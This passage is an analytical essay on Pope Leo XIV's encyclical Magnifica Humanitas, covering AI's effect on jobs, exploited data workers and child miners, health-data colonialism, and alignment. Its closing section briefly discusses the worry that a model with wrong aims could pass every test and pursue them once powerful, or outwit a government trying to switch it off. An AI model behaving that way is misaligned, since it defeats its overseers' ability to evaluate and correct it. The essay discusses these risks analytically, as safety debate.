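The company could keep those 30 jobs and still make them miserable. If the AI agents answer every easy question, the remaining staff will spend all day with the angriest callers. A company that took the quality of work seriously would measure this, and might limit the hours each person spends on these calls or let staff decide how to resolve complaints.

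Under paragraph 164, a company could not let a program choose which workers lose their jobs without giving those workers an explanation and a way to challenge the decision. Customers should likewise be able to reach a person who can restore their account if an AI agent cuts it off. The criteria on investment and fairness mostly concern governments. A software company cannot reform unemployment insurance, but it can pay its taxes and stop lobbying against a better system.

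Leo's criteria don't settle whether 30 departures are acceptable. The departures might count as a systematic sacrifice of jobs, since the company was already profitable, or as a reasonable transition with generous help. It's also unclear what the company should do if a rival dismisses its whole support department and cuts its prices. The first company might then lose so many customers that all 100 people lose their jobs. Leo's answer is regulation that would bind the rival too, but that gives little guidance to a manager who has to decide before such a law exists.

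Retraining also requires jobs to retrain for. If an AI system can do the new jobs two years later, the company will have to retrain its workers again, with fewer vacancies to offer.

The company could also avoid dismissals by not replacing people who leave, and the staff might gladly agree. Within a few years the department would be almost empty, and the people who lost out would be applicants the company never hired. Paragraph 156 protects "workers", and it is hard to see how people who have not been hired could take part in the negotiations. The employment evidence suggests that this gap is serious.

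### The effect on jobs by late 2026

The United States has the most detailed figures, and they do not show mass unemployment. The unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Hiring was weak, however. Economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*), but the country lost 6,000.

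Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month. They also estimated that, since 2022, construction jobs connected with data centres had grown by 319,000 more than the general construction trend. Lichtenberg warns against subtracting one number from the other. The layoff count includes only cuts that companies announced and blamed on AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The construction figure is an estimate of growth above trend, and those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

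In June, Goldman used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects. That is small for an economy with roughly 160 million people on its payrolls. The number of layoffs blamed on AI has also varied widely from month to month. Employers attributed a record 38,579 announced cuts to AI in May but only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Some companies may cite AI because it sounds better than falling sales, and others may have reasons not to mention it.

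Goldman sees a drag on employment in customer service, the work in the example above, and in marketing, graphic design and some technology jobs. In August the bank described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, Wilkins reports, the bank had written in a memo that they were spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

The best evidence about young workers comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They used ADP payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 to compare occupations in which AI can do much of the work ("exposed" occupations) with those in which it can do less. They found no widespread displacement across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of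 young people in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19 per cent is a relative figure and does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, for instance, a 19 per cent gap would put the exposed group at about 89. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, reports that the gap has widened since they first described it in August 2025.

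Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, doubts that AI is to blame. He argues that employers are neither hiring nor firing much, and that entry-level applicants always suffer when that happens. Fortune (2026) quotes Brynjolfsson's answer: "Whatever it is, it's not going away." Slok's argument explains a poor market for all beginners better than it explains a gap between young people in occupations more and less exposed to AI, unless employers in the exposed occupations slowed their hiring for some other reason. AI seems the more likely cause of at least part of the gap, though payroll records alone cannot prove it.

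Older workers are less likely to miss out on a job because of AI, but they suffer more if they lose one. According to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026), workers aged 35 and over are hurt most among those displaced by AI, and finding another job takes about five weeks longer.

The "rapid contraction" that Leo describes as a legitimate fear had not happened by the end of 2026. The evidence better supports his concern about the young, which makes paragraph 169, on ways into the workforce, more relevant than paragraph 156, on protections for existing staff. A government that followed only paragraph 156 could keep everyone over thirty in work and still leave graduates unable to find a first job. This evidence is little guide to what would happen if AI became able to do nearly all office work, as some of the forecasters in the last section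 expect within two years.

### Leo's speeches on work since the encyclical

In December 2025, Leo told employment consultants that work should center on the person and the family, with capital, the market and profit secondary (Catholic News Agency, 2025). He has returned to the subject several times since May 2026.

On 21 August, Leo XIV (2026) told a network of Catholic legislators in *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, "Your task is not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely". He described a "subtle form of domination" that arises, among other cases, when "the dignity of workers is subordinated to the optimization of systems". That was his only direct reference to workers, and he did not mention unemployment or retraining. He missed an opportunity, since his listeners could have introduced bills to put paragraph 156 into law.

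On 5 October Leo met the only two labour associations in Vatican City, one for lay employees and one for women. *Papa Leão XIV alerta para perigo da inteligência artificial no trabalho humano* (Adibuah, 2026) reports that he repeated the teaching of paragraph 149, that work is a requirement of the human condition and not a mere instrument. He said that AI made it more important than ever to focus on the person and the dignity of work. The setting was unusual because Leo, as head of state, is ultimately these people's employer, so his criteria would apply to him if the Vatican replaced its own clerks with software.

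Leo was more pointed in his speech on 9 November at the Catholic university in Buenos Aires, where his audience included workers, business owners, trade unionists and members of popular movements, which organise people in informal work. In the Vatican's text, *Viaggio Apostolico in Argentina* (Leo XIV, 2026), he quoted John Paul on work as a share in the Creator's activity and insisted that the economy must serve the person. He argued that where a few people dominate, work becomes exploitation and employers value workers only for their efficiency.

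Pope Leo XIV demands that access to work for all remain a priority of public policy (Lejtman, *El mensaje del papa León XIV en la UCA*, 2026). He warns that depriving people of work wounds their dignity (Gestión, *El papa advierte que la inteligencia artificial desregulada puede poner en riesgo*, 2026). He also wrote on X that a business that measures success only by profit becomes "a structure of sin that generates exclusion" (Open Magazine, *Pope Leo XIV Warns Unregulated AI Puts Jobs and Workers’ Dignity at*).

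Open Magazine took the Argentine remarks as a message to President Javier Milei, whose government has been cutting public spending. Milei, an economist, wants a much smaller state, and people who share his outlook have several reasons to resist what Leo asks.

### Objections from market economists

Machines have been destroying jobs for two centuries, yet total employment has grown. When the software company saves $4 million on support, it cuts its prices, invests the money or pays it to shareholders, and someone eventually spends it on things other people make. An economist who trusts this process will think Leo gives existing jobs too much weight relative to those that do not exist yet. Few people in 2022, for example, would have predicted how much work AI would create for electricians through the boom in data-centre construction.

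Leo would reply that the people who lose are often not the people who gain. A fifty-year-old support worker in Ohio will probably not become an electrician in Louisiana. Recovery can also take decades, as it did for British workers in the early nineteenth century, and it may never come if AI can do the new jobs too.

Economists can argue from comparative advantage that there would still be work for people even if AI were better at everything. Computing power would be limited, so it would pay to use it where AI's lead was greatest and hire people for the rest. This reasoning is sound, but it shows only that employers would find some wage worth paying, not that anyone could live on it. Catholic teaching has rejected the market wage as the test of a fair wage since 1891, so the argument would not satisfy Leo even if every unemployed person found work.

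Economists also worry that protecting workers discourages employers from hiring them. If a company must safeguard and retrain everyone it employs before it can automate, a cautious manager will hire fewer people. Young applicants, who already appear to be falling behind, would suffer most. This seems to me a more serious problem for paragraph 156 than the argument about future jobs.

Much depends on who pays for workers to adapt. Denmark lets employers dismiss people fairly easily but gives the unemployed generous benefits and training. A similar system would share the cost of adaptation without making it risky for employers to hire. This is compatible with Leo's text because he asks that workers be protected but does not forbid dismissals. His demand that "every" introduction of AI come with verifiable measures is harder to defend as law. Taken literally, it would cover a bakery with two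 employees that buys a program to order its flour. A sensible legislature would exempt small firms and minor uses, but it would then have to define "minor".

### The dispute over a basic income

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whatever they earn and whether or not they work. Its supporters share Leo's fear that automation will leave many people poor, but they object to the priority he gives to jobs.

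Leo teaches that every person has full worth simply by existing, so it may seem inconsistent for him to insist that people should live "with dignity" through their own work. He can reply that work "expresses and enhances" dignity, as paragraph 149 puts it, but does not create it. An unemployed woman keeps her ontological dignity, the worth she has by existing, though she may lose some social or existential dignity. This answers the objection but leaves open whether a job is the only way to restore what she has lost.

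Supporters of a basic income think people can work in most of the ways that paragraph 148 describes without having a paid job. A man who looks after his mother, coaches a football team and repairs his neighbours' bicycles, all unpaid, is using his abilities, supporting his family and cooperating with others. With a basic income he could afford to do more of this. Leo might answer that many people find it hard to organise such a life for themselves, and that a job gives them tasks, colleagues and a reason to get up.

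Research on unemployment partly supports each side. People who lose their jobs usually become unhappier than the loss of income alone would explain, as Leo would expect. But Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, found that long-term unemployed people in Germany became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, though they still had no job. This is probably because nobody expects pensioners to work. If so, some of the harm of unemployment comes from the shame of not having a job when most people have one, and that harm might diminish in a society where few people had jobs. Counting on this would be risky, since pensioners usually have a working life to look back on.

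Trials of cash payments give little reason to fear that people would give up work at once. Vivalt and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. But they knew the payments would end and lived in an economy with plenty of jobs, so the trial can't show how people would respond to permanent payments if the jobs were gone.

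A basic income would also increase workers' bargaining power. Leo XIII said that a worker who accepts a bad wage out of need is a victim of force. Someone with enough to live on could refuse that wage, or a job in which software monitored every pause. Leo XIV has no obvious reason to reject a basic income. He opposes aid only as "the sole response", and Francis wrote in *Let Us Dream* (2020) that it was time to explore a universal basic income. A Catholic could support a modest one alongside the retraining and job protection in paragraph 156.

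The two positions conflict more sharply if AI can do nearly everything. Access to work for all would then mean paying people to do what machines do better, and workers would know that their jobs were a kind of charity. The essay *Magnifica Humanitas: Purpose, Thread, New Ideas, and the Missing Theology of Labor*, from the website Catholic Stand, criticizes Leo's account of work for falling back on the categories of 1891 and 1981. That is fair to most of the chapter, but in paragraph 154 Leo writes that where work diminishes or changes radically, people "must rethink the nature of work and its connection to citizenship" so that unemployment does not shut anyone out of society, though he doesn't say how.

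Supporters of a basic income have a more definite proposal for that world, but paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost more than $3 trillion a year before any savings on other benefits. If wages had collapsed, most of the money would have to come from the owners of the machines, whom the encyclical would also tax (paragraph 164).

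## The hidden workers and the data behind AI systems

Leo also writes about people who have work because of AI. Paragraphs 173 to 179 of *Magnifica Humanitas* cover people who label data, moderate violent posts or mine minerals, as well as people in poor regions whose health records are worth money to others. He discusses them mostly under the heading "Breaking the chains of new forms of slavery", where he also apologises for how long the Church took to condemn historical slavery.

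AI companies need these workers at several stages. To build a program that recognises pedestrians, a company pays people to outline the pedestrians in thousands of photographs, and the program learns to draw similar outlines. To improve a chatbot, it pays people to compare pairs of answers and trains the model to produce answers like the ones they prefer. Building filters for harmful text requires nastier work. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing firm, whose staff in Nairobi read passages about child abuse, torture and suicide and labelled what each contained. OpenAI needed the labels to train a filter to catch such text.

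### What Leo condemns

In paragraph 173, Leo XIV writes that much of the digital economy relies on "the silent work of millions of people", mostly women and many of them young, who work for minimal wages. He considers mining even harsher, because children crush ore in dangerous conditions and their bodies are worn down "so that computational flow may continue uninterruptedly". He also describes criminal networks that use online platforms, messaging and anonymous payments to recruit and control trafficking victims, very often minors.

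In paragraph 178, Leo argues that poor regions face a new kind of extraction, "colonial in another form", in which outsiders collect health records, genetic maps and population figures, often in the name of aid or research. Whoever holds a whole people's health data can predict their needs and decide, before anyone else does, who gets medicines and investment.

Leo uses the word slavery loosely. In paragraph 175 he calls trafficking a contemporary form of slavery, which is a common view. His heading covers both trafficking and underpaid data labelling, though he does not call labellers slaves, and most of them can resign. Trafficking is also only loosely connected with AI. The United Nations human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminals were holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and forcing them to run online scams. Fake job advertisements had lured many of them there. This fits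 Leo's description of traffickers using digital platforms, but they could do it without AI.

### The apology for slavery

In paragraph 176 Leo acknowledges that church institutions once owned slaves and that early modern popes, at the request of kings, legitimised forms of subjugation, including in some cases the enslavement of "infidels". Nicholas V gave the king of Portugal such permission in 1452. Leo dates the Church's first formal, absolute and universal condemnation of slavery to the nineteenth century, notably under Leo XIII, and asks for pardon in the Church's name.

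Earlier popes had condemned slavery in part. Paul III forbade the enslavement of Indigenous Americans in 1537, and Gregory XVI condemned the slave trade in 1839. Leo XIII wrote against slavery to the bishops of Brazil on 5 May 1888, too late to change much, since Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish it eight days later.

In paragraph 177, Leo XIV explains that he is apologising here because he wants the Church to speak early enough this time that it will not have to ask for pardon again. Slavery lasted partly because respectable people used sugar without ever seeing the plantations, and people who use a chatbot seldom see its data workers either. The apology also protects Leo from the obvious retort that the Church is accusing companies of complicity while keeping quiet about its own record.

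The comparison with slavery has limits. The law treated slaves as property and gave them almost no way to challenge their owners, whereas moderators in Nairobi can sue, and many have.

### Data workers in Kenya, Ghana and the United States

Sama began labelling data for Meta in 2017, and by 2019 its Nairobi office was moderating content for the whole African region, according to Tech-ish. In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued both companies over working conditions. Another 43 moderators went to court in March 2023, arguing that Meta was responsible for their conditions because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026, *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*). The case now has 184 claimants, and in February 2026 the court postponed its ruling again.

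HapaKenya (2026) reports that the Kenyan suits allege human trafficking as well as unfair dismissal, and that the petitioners want more than $1.6 billion. The usual definition of trafficking includes recruitment by deception, and Motaung, who is South African, says he moved to Kenya for the job without knowing what he would have to watch.

In December 2024, lawyers also filed reports from a Kenyan psychiatrist who had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the claimants. Because people who sue are not a random sample, the diagnoses are not evidence of how common the disorder is among moderators in general, but they do show that the harm went well beyond a few employees.

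Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* quotes Sama as saying that its teams receive living wages, full medical benefits and on-site counselling from licensed practitioners. Former workers, however, complain of low wages and too little mental health support, according to Kamau's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (2026). TIME found that the staff who labelled text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contract paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said the fee also had to cover its other costs. Both sides could be right about counselling, since an hour with a counsellor may do little for someone who then goes back to the same videos.

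Sama gave up content moderation in 2023 and concentrated on labelling data. In April 2026 Meta ended its labelling contract as well, and Sama announced 1,108 layoffs. Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that by November Sama was selling off its assets and blaming lawsuits.

The liquidation makes the argument about Meta's control far more important, because if the court holds only Sama liable, the moderators may win and still collect very little. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, wants compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

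Kenyan courts have at least been willing to hear cases against Meta. In a separate suit over hate speech during Ethiopia's civil war, Meta argued that Kenyan law did not apply to it because it was not registered in the country. The High Court disagreed because Facebook content was being reviewed in Nairobi when the petitioners filed their case. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) notes that Sama stopped that work three months later. Gathimba also thinks the Kenyan government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. Sama took its legal troubles to the president, according to *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026).

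Complaints continued after Meta changed contractors. In April 2025 the Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that moderators of Meta content in Accra, Ghana, had depression, anxiety and insomnia. They worked for Majorel, a subsidiary of the French company Teleperformance. Basic pay started at about 1,300 cedis a month, roughly £64, and bonuses could bring the total to about 4,900 cedis. Lawyers were preparing claims. Teleperformance said it paid several times the minimum wage and offered psychological support.

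Americans have sued as well. In January 2025 a group of workers in California accused Scale AI, a large labelling company, of exposing them to disturbing material without adequate protection. Scale said it warned workers about sensitive content and let them opt out. In other suits filed around the same time, workers accused the company of underpaying them by wrongly classing them as independent contractors. Contractors usually have no paid sick leave, which is a serious gap if the work makes people ill.

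Some data work pays much better. As models improved, companies began hiring doctors, lawyers and physicists to write and mark difficult problems. Mercor, an American firm that recruits them, said in 2025 that its contractors averaged more than $85 an hour. Leo's phrase "minimal wages" describes only the lower-paid part of this market. His statement that the workers are predominantly women is also doubtful. In a 2021 report, the International Labour Organization found that only about four in ten workers on online platforms were women, and fewer in developing countries, though its survey covered freelancers of many kinds, not just data workers.

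The evidence from Kenya and Ghana supports the Pope's main point. It is strongest for content moderators, who see the worst material, and weaker for people who label street scenes. These jobs may be bad, but many of the workers also risk losing them, a danger he describes elsewhere in the chapter. In 2026, Sama dismissed 1,108 people at two weeks' notice.

### Cobalt, coltan and rare earths

Leo is probably mistaken when he writes that children crush "the materials from which rare earth elements are extracted". Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, including neodymium, which is used in the magnets in hard drives and loudspeakers. China mines most of them, largely in industrial operations. The best-documented child labour is in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where people dig by hand for cobalt and tantalum (from coltan ore), which are not rare earths.

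Congo produces more than 70 per cent of the world's cobalt, according to Techpoint Africa. It reports that miners there work without protective gear, often for a dollar a day, and that a growing number of them are out-of-school children. The US Department of Labor's 2024 list of goods made with child labour includes cobalt, tantalum ore and tin ore from Congo. In January 2026 a collapse at the Rubaya coltan mines in eastern Congo killed more than 200 people, and a spokesman for the rebel-appointed governor told Reuters that children were among them.

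Pope Francis was more specific when he visited Congo in 2023 and denounced child labour in its mines. ACI Africa linked the problem to demand for cobalt, which is used in rechargeable batteries.

The slip matters because mining laws name particular minerals. The European Union's rules on conflict minerals cover tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, but not cobalt. A company that followed Leo's wording and traced only its neodymium would learn nothing about the children in Congo's cobalt mines.

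It's also hard to say how much of this suffering is due to AI. Tantalum is used in the capacitors on many circuit boards, including those in servers. Cobalt is used mostly in batteries, so it is linked to AI mainly through the phones and laptops on which people use AI, and electric cars now use more cobalt than either. Children would still be mining even if every AI company closed. Leo's phrase "devices and microprocessors" is broad enough to cover uses other than AI, but readers could easily conclude that chatbots are the main cause.

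### Health data and economic colonialism

The closest recent test of paragraph 178 involves the United States government, which has been negotiating new health agreements with African countries since it dismantled its aid agency. It has been asking for access to their citizens' health data in return for aid. Uganda agreed in December 2025, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished in July 2026. If it had refused, it would probably have lost more than a billion dollars for treating HIV, malaria and other diseases. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, called the choice "the essence of digital colonialism". Zambia, Zimbabwe and Ghana rejected the first terms they received.

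This supports Leo's warning that outsiders may collect data under the pretext of aid. It is not evidence that anyone used the data to train predictive models or steer investment, which is the part of his argument that concerns AI. The three refusals also suggest that poor countries have some bargaining power, though a country with a worse epidemic might not dare to use it.

Keeping the data at home would make it harder to improve predictions of disease for Africans, which are less accurate because most people in genetic studies have European ancestry. Leo wants individuals to decide how others use their data and for whose benefit, but he does not ask anyone to stop sharing it. Uganda's agreement could not meet his standard because a government consented on behalf of millions of patients.

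Leo XIV returned to the subject in his August 2026 address to Catholic legislators. He warned that AI could leave poorer nations "increasingly reliant on wealthier ones" and become a vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism", and he referred his listeners to paragraphs 178 and 179 of the encyclical. In *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026), Christopher Hale, who writes a newsletter about the pope, calls the speech a redelivery of the encyclical. That is mostly fair, but the emphasis shifted from data leaving poor countries, the subject of paragraph 178, to technology arriving in them. A ministry that runs its hospitals on a foreign company's AI could keep every patient record in the country and still be helpless if the company doubled its price. The warning about "ideological" colonialism also concerns whose values come with the software, and Leo told the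 legislators that no single ideology should dictate the values in AI systems.

Léocadie Lushombo, a Congolese theologian at the Jesuit School of Theology in California, spoke beside Leo at the encyclical's launch in May. She once worked on evaluating the harms of mining in Congo, according to Santa Clara University's *Jesuit School of Theology’s Léocadie Lushombo tapped for Pope Leo XIV’s encyclical*. In her commentary, Lushombo (2026) quotes a Congolese miner who said "We work on our graves", and says such miners earn less than $2 a day. She lists cobalt, nickel, copper and lithium separately from rare earths, which implicitly corrects the encyclical.

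Lushombo also fears that AI will make learning a private transaction and weaken cultures in which people learn together, leaving people more exposed to exploitation. In an interview with Vatican News, she said that Africans are becoming mere consumers of whatever technology companies offer. She called the result "structural sin", meaning injustice that institutions reproduce whatever any one person intends. Her evidence for this is mainly what she sees on her twice-yearly visits to Congo, so it is thinner than the evidence on mining. She does not consider the encyclical hostile to AI. *What Does ChatGPT Have to Do With Slavery?* (McKeown, 2026) reports that she wants local communities to help design solutions and that she praised Leo's attention to digital workers as "prophetic".

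### What Leo's remedies would change

In paragraph 179 Leo asks for three things:

- Technology supply chains should become more transparent, so that no company gains an advantage from hidden exploitation.
- Companies and investors should check for abuses in advance, giving priority to protecting workers, fighting forced labour and assessing the social effects of businesses built on data.
- Digital platforms should cooperate with authorities and civil society to stop traffickers from using them.

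Transparency would help most with minerals, because ore from many small pits is mixed before it reaches a smelter and a buyer may not know its origin. It would have done less for the moderators, because Sama's work for Meta has been public knowledge since 2022 and they are still waiting for a ruling. They need a rule that holds the client responsible for how its contractor treats them, and paragraph 179 does not call for one. The paragraph also does not mention pay, although Leo XIII's principle that a wage must support the worker would apply to a labeller in Nairobi.

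Advance checks can also backfire. A company that finds abuses at a supplier may leave, which protects its reputation but puts the workers out of a job. If a phone maker switches to another mine, a child whose family depends on digging cobalt is no better off unless someone pays for school and replaces the lost income. The encyclical would be stronger if it asked companies to stay and repair the harm.

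### Why accounts of catastrophic risk leave these workers out

Much of the omission comes from how catastrophic risk is defined. California's Senate Bill 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if an AI model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The Nairobi diagnoses number more than 50, but they built up over years, and the workers fell ill while doing work for a technology company, before any model had caused harm. Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities would never come across these cases. The remedies are also familiar, such as labour inspectors and courts, so there is little for someone trained in computer science to work on.

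People who rank risks by scale would defend the omission. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives, and work that cut the chance to 0.99 per cent would save 800,000 lives on average. No reform of content moderation could match that. They would add that courts can compensate injured moderators but not the dead, and that the catastrophe would kill data workers and miners too.

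The arithmetic is correct if the work lowers the risk, which is hard to know. It is a sound guide for a donor or a young researcher choosing a cause, but it doesn't excuse a company that is causing the harm itself. Leo complains that AI companies profit from exploitation, and their duty to stop does not depend on whether a larger problem exists elsewhere. Ending exploitation and lowering the risk would also rarely compete for money. An extra $5 an hour for the 1,108 workers whom Sama dismissed would have cost about $11 million a year, and Meta's revenue in 2024 was more than $160 billion.

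People who fear an AI catastrophe also have a selfish reason to care about data workers, because these workers' ratings shape how models behave. If a tired rater with 30 seconds for each item approves a confident but false answer, that rating trains the model to sound confident even when it is wrong.

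## What the encyclical says, and leaves out, about alignment and the pace of AI

In the third chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV objects to a few firms largely deciding what chatbots treat as right and wrong. The firms have this influence because they write the guidelines that people follow when rating a chatbot's answers. Paragraphs 92 to 117 contain most of his teaching on AI as a technology, including how it works, who should be responsible for it and how fast people should adopt it. He does not discuss whether AI might escape human control.

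The chapter builds on Pope Francis's idea of a "technocratic paradigm", in which people judge what matters by efficiency, control and profit alone. Leo thinks AI strengthens this paradigm. He turns to AI itself only in paragraph 97, where he says he does not intend to cover the subject comprehensively.

### "Cultivated" systems

In paragraph 98, Leo admits that anything he writes about AI may soon be out of date, and that everyone has only a limited understanding of how AI systems work, "including those who design them". He calls these systems more "cultivated" than "built", because developers set up a framework within which the intelligence "grows".

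This is a fair description. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, which a program adjusts during training. Engineers can read all of them afterwards and still not know why the model answered a question as it did.

Leo goes slightly too far when he writes that the internal representations of these systems "remain, at present, unknown", because researchers have identified some of them. In 2024, for example, a team at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of its models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation. But such findings explain only a small part of what a model does, so his main point still holds.

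Writers who fear an AI catastrophe liked this paragraph. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls it "very much spot on" in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*. In *RTMH Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas on AI*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary on the whole encyclical, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers it one of the document's best statements. A commenter on his post recognised the metaphor from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Leo may have got it elsewhere, since AI researchers often speak of growing their models.

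Yudkowsky and Soares start from the same premise, but they fear that a model that has learned the wrong aims may behave well in every test and still pursue those aims once it is powerful enough to succeed. Leo concludes only that the world needs more scientific research and more "moral and spiritual discernment". Both would help, but he never mentions that a system nobody fully understands might have the wrong aims.

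### Imitation without understanding

In paragraph 99 Leo warns against equating AI with human intelligence. He writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions" of it, though they often surpass people in speed and computational capacity. In his account, they have no body, feel no joy or pain, and do not know from within what love or work means. They also have no moral conscience and "do not understand what they produce". He distinguishes their learning, which is statistical adaptation to data and feedback, from the way a person grows through choices, mistakes and forgiveness.

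Mowshowitz complains that Leo asserts all this mostly without argument. He thinks the paragraph lets Leo treat AI as a mere tool for good and so avoid every question about existential risk. Häggström also suspects this paragraph explains why Leo leaves out existential risk. He sees some tension with paragraph 98, where Leo admits that nobody knows how these systems work, because here Leo is so sure of what goes on inside them.

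Häggström compares Leo's view with that of academic critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who helped popularise the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models. He thinks their argument fails because it infers from a system's simple parts that the whole cannot be intelligent, yet human brains are also made of simple parts, namely atoms. Leo has an answer that secular critics lack, since he believes that people have immortal souls as well as brains. Häggström thinks this belief is wrong but finds Leo's position coherent.

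The disagreement about souls matters less for safety than either side might think. Even if Leo is right that no machine will ever understand anything, it doesn't follow that machines are safe. A chess program doesn't understand what a king is or what losing would be like, yet it still beats the world champion. In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that the main concern about AI was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

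The best-known argument for a view like Leo's supports Russell. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass questions under the door, and he follows the rules to pass back perfect answers. Searle concluded that the man could produce the right output without understanding Chinese. If Searle is right, the people outside cannot tell from the answers whether the man understands Chinese, and the answers affect them the same way in either case. If the answers were instructions for breaking into a bank's computers, the bank would lose its money whether or not he understood them.

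Someone could defend the inference by claiming that competence requires understanding. A system without understanding might do well on familiar tasks but fail at anything long and unfamiliar, such as outwitting a government that was trying to switch it off. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it is a prediction about performance, not a claim about souls, so experiments could refute it. Leo's warning in paragraph 98 applies here too. Anyone relying on the hypothesis for protection would have to keep checking that it held for the newest models.

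Paragraph 99 even contains a reason to worry. Leo denies that AI has a conscience, feels anything or bears responsibility for consequences. Most people who could do great harm are held back partly by conscience, pity or fear of having to answer for it. If Leo is right, a very capable system would have none of these restraints unless engineers managed to build in a substitute.

### Responsibility and a slower pace

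Before discussing responsibility, Leo spends several paragraphs on decisions that people delegate to software. He worries that biased systems acquire a "veneer of neutrality and objectivity", and that a machine has no compassion and no "hope that people are able to change". Mowshowitz replies that the same objection applies to any written law. He also argues that strict rules often serve the poor better than human discretion does, because the poor have fewer connections. His example is American universities that stopped requiring the SAT, a standardised admissions test, in the name of fairness. He thinks poor students lost places as a result, because they do better under the test than under "holistic" judgments of character. Leo could accept this example and still want every rejected applicant to be able to appeal to a person.

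In paragraph 105, Leo demands clear responsibility for what AI systems do. By his own account, developers do not fully understand these systems, but the law already holds people responsible in similar cases. If a zoo's tiger escapes and mauls someone, the zoo is usually liable even if its keepers were careful, because it chose to keep a dangerous animal whose behaviour it could not fully predict. A similar rule for AI would give companies a strong reason to study their systems before selling them.

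Liability is least effective at deterring companies from risking the greatest harms. A company that expects to pay for a leak of customer records will spend money to prevent one. But if it caused a pandemic that killed millions, the damages would exceed everything it owns, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to sue.

In paragraph 106, Leo defends "prudence, rigorous evaluation and even, at times, a slower pace in adopting AI". This gives only limited support to people who fear catastrophe, because it concerns how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital that waits a year before it lets software read its scans protects its patients from a poorly tested product. The delay has little effect on the company training a more powerful model, except to reduce its income in the meantime. Many people who fear loss of control accept wide use of today's models but want to slow the development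 of much stronger ones.

In paragraph 107, Leo asks for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", and he does not limit this to the adoption of AI. Häggström welcomes the passage as a defence of society's ability to "pull the brakes". Mowshowitz, who shares most of Häggström's fears, takes it to be about the spread of AI through the economy. He does not want to slow that spread, and he expects the consultations Leo has in mind to produce mainly obstruction. Leo's wording allows either reading, but his wish for communities to be able to "participate and ask questions" suggests a town deciding about a school or a clinic more than a government inspecting an AI laboratory.

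The encyclical's biblical images also suggest that Leo cares more about who takes part than about speed. He contrasts the Tower of Babel, which he associates with a powerful few imposing a single plan, with Nehemiah's rebuilding of the walls of Jerusalem. In the Book of Nehemiah, families and trades each repair a stretch of wall, often the part opposite their own houses, and the work takes only 52 days.

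### Alignment when a few people choose the values

Leo mentions alignment by name in paragraph 107. He writes that "merely calling for the moralization of machines" is not enough, and that people must also be able to openly discuss the ethical frameworks behind AI and hold them to "shared standards of social justice". Otherwise, he warns, whoever controls AI will impose a moral vision that becomes "the invisible infrastructure of these systems".

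Leo's words "merely" and "also" show that he is adding a condition to alignment, not opposing it. His concern is realistic, because a company's decisions about how its chatbot should discuss abortion or a disputed border reach far more people than a newspaper editorial does, and most users never learn who made those decisions.

Companies could address this. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules, which overlapped roughly 50% with its own and put more emphasis on impartiality. The exercise met part of Leo's condition, but 1,000 Americans cannot represent people in Kenya or Argentina, and Anthropic remained free to ignore the participants' choices.

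But paragraph 107 does not address the technical problem of alignment, which is how to get an AI system to follow any values reliably. In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished this from the normative problem of deciding which values the system should follow. When Leo warns that those who control AI will impose their moral vision, he assumes that they know how to make AI follow it, while alignment researchers worry that nobody does.

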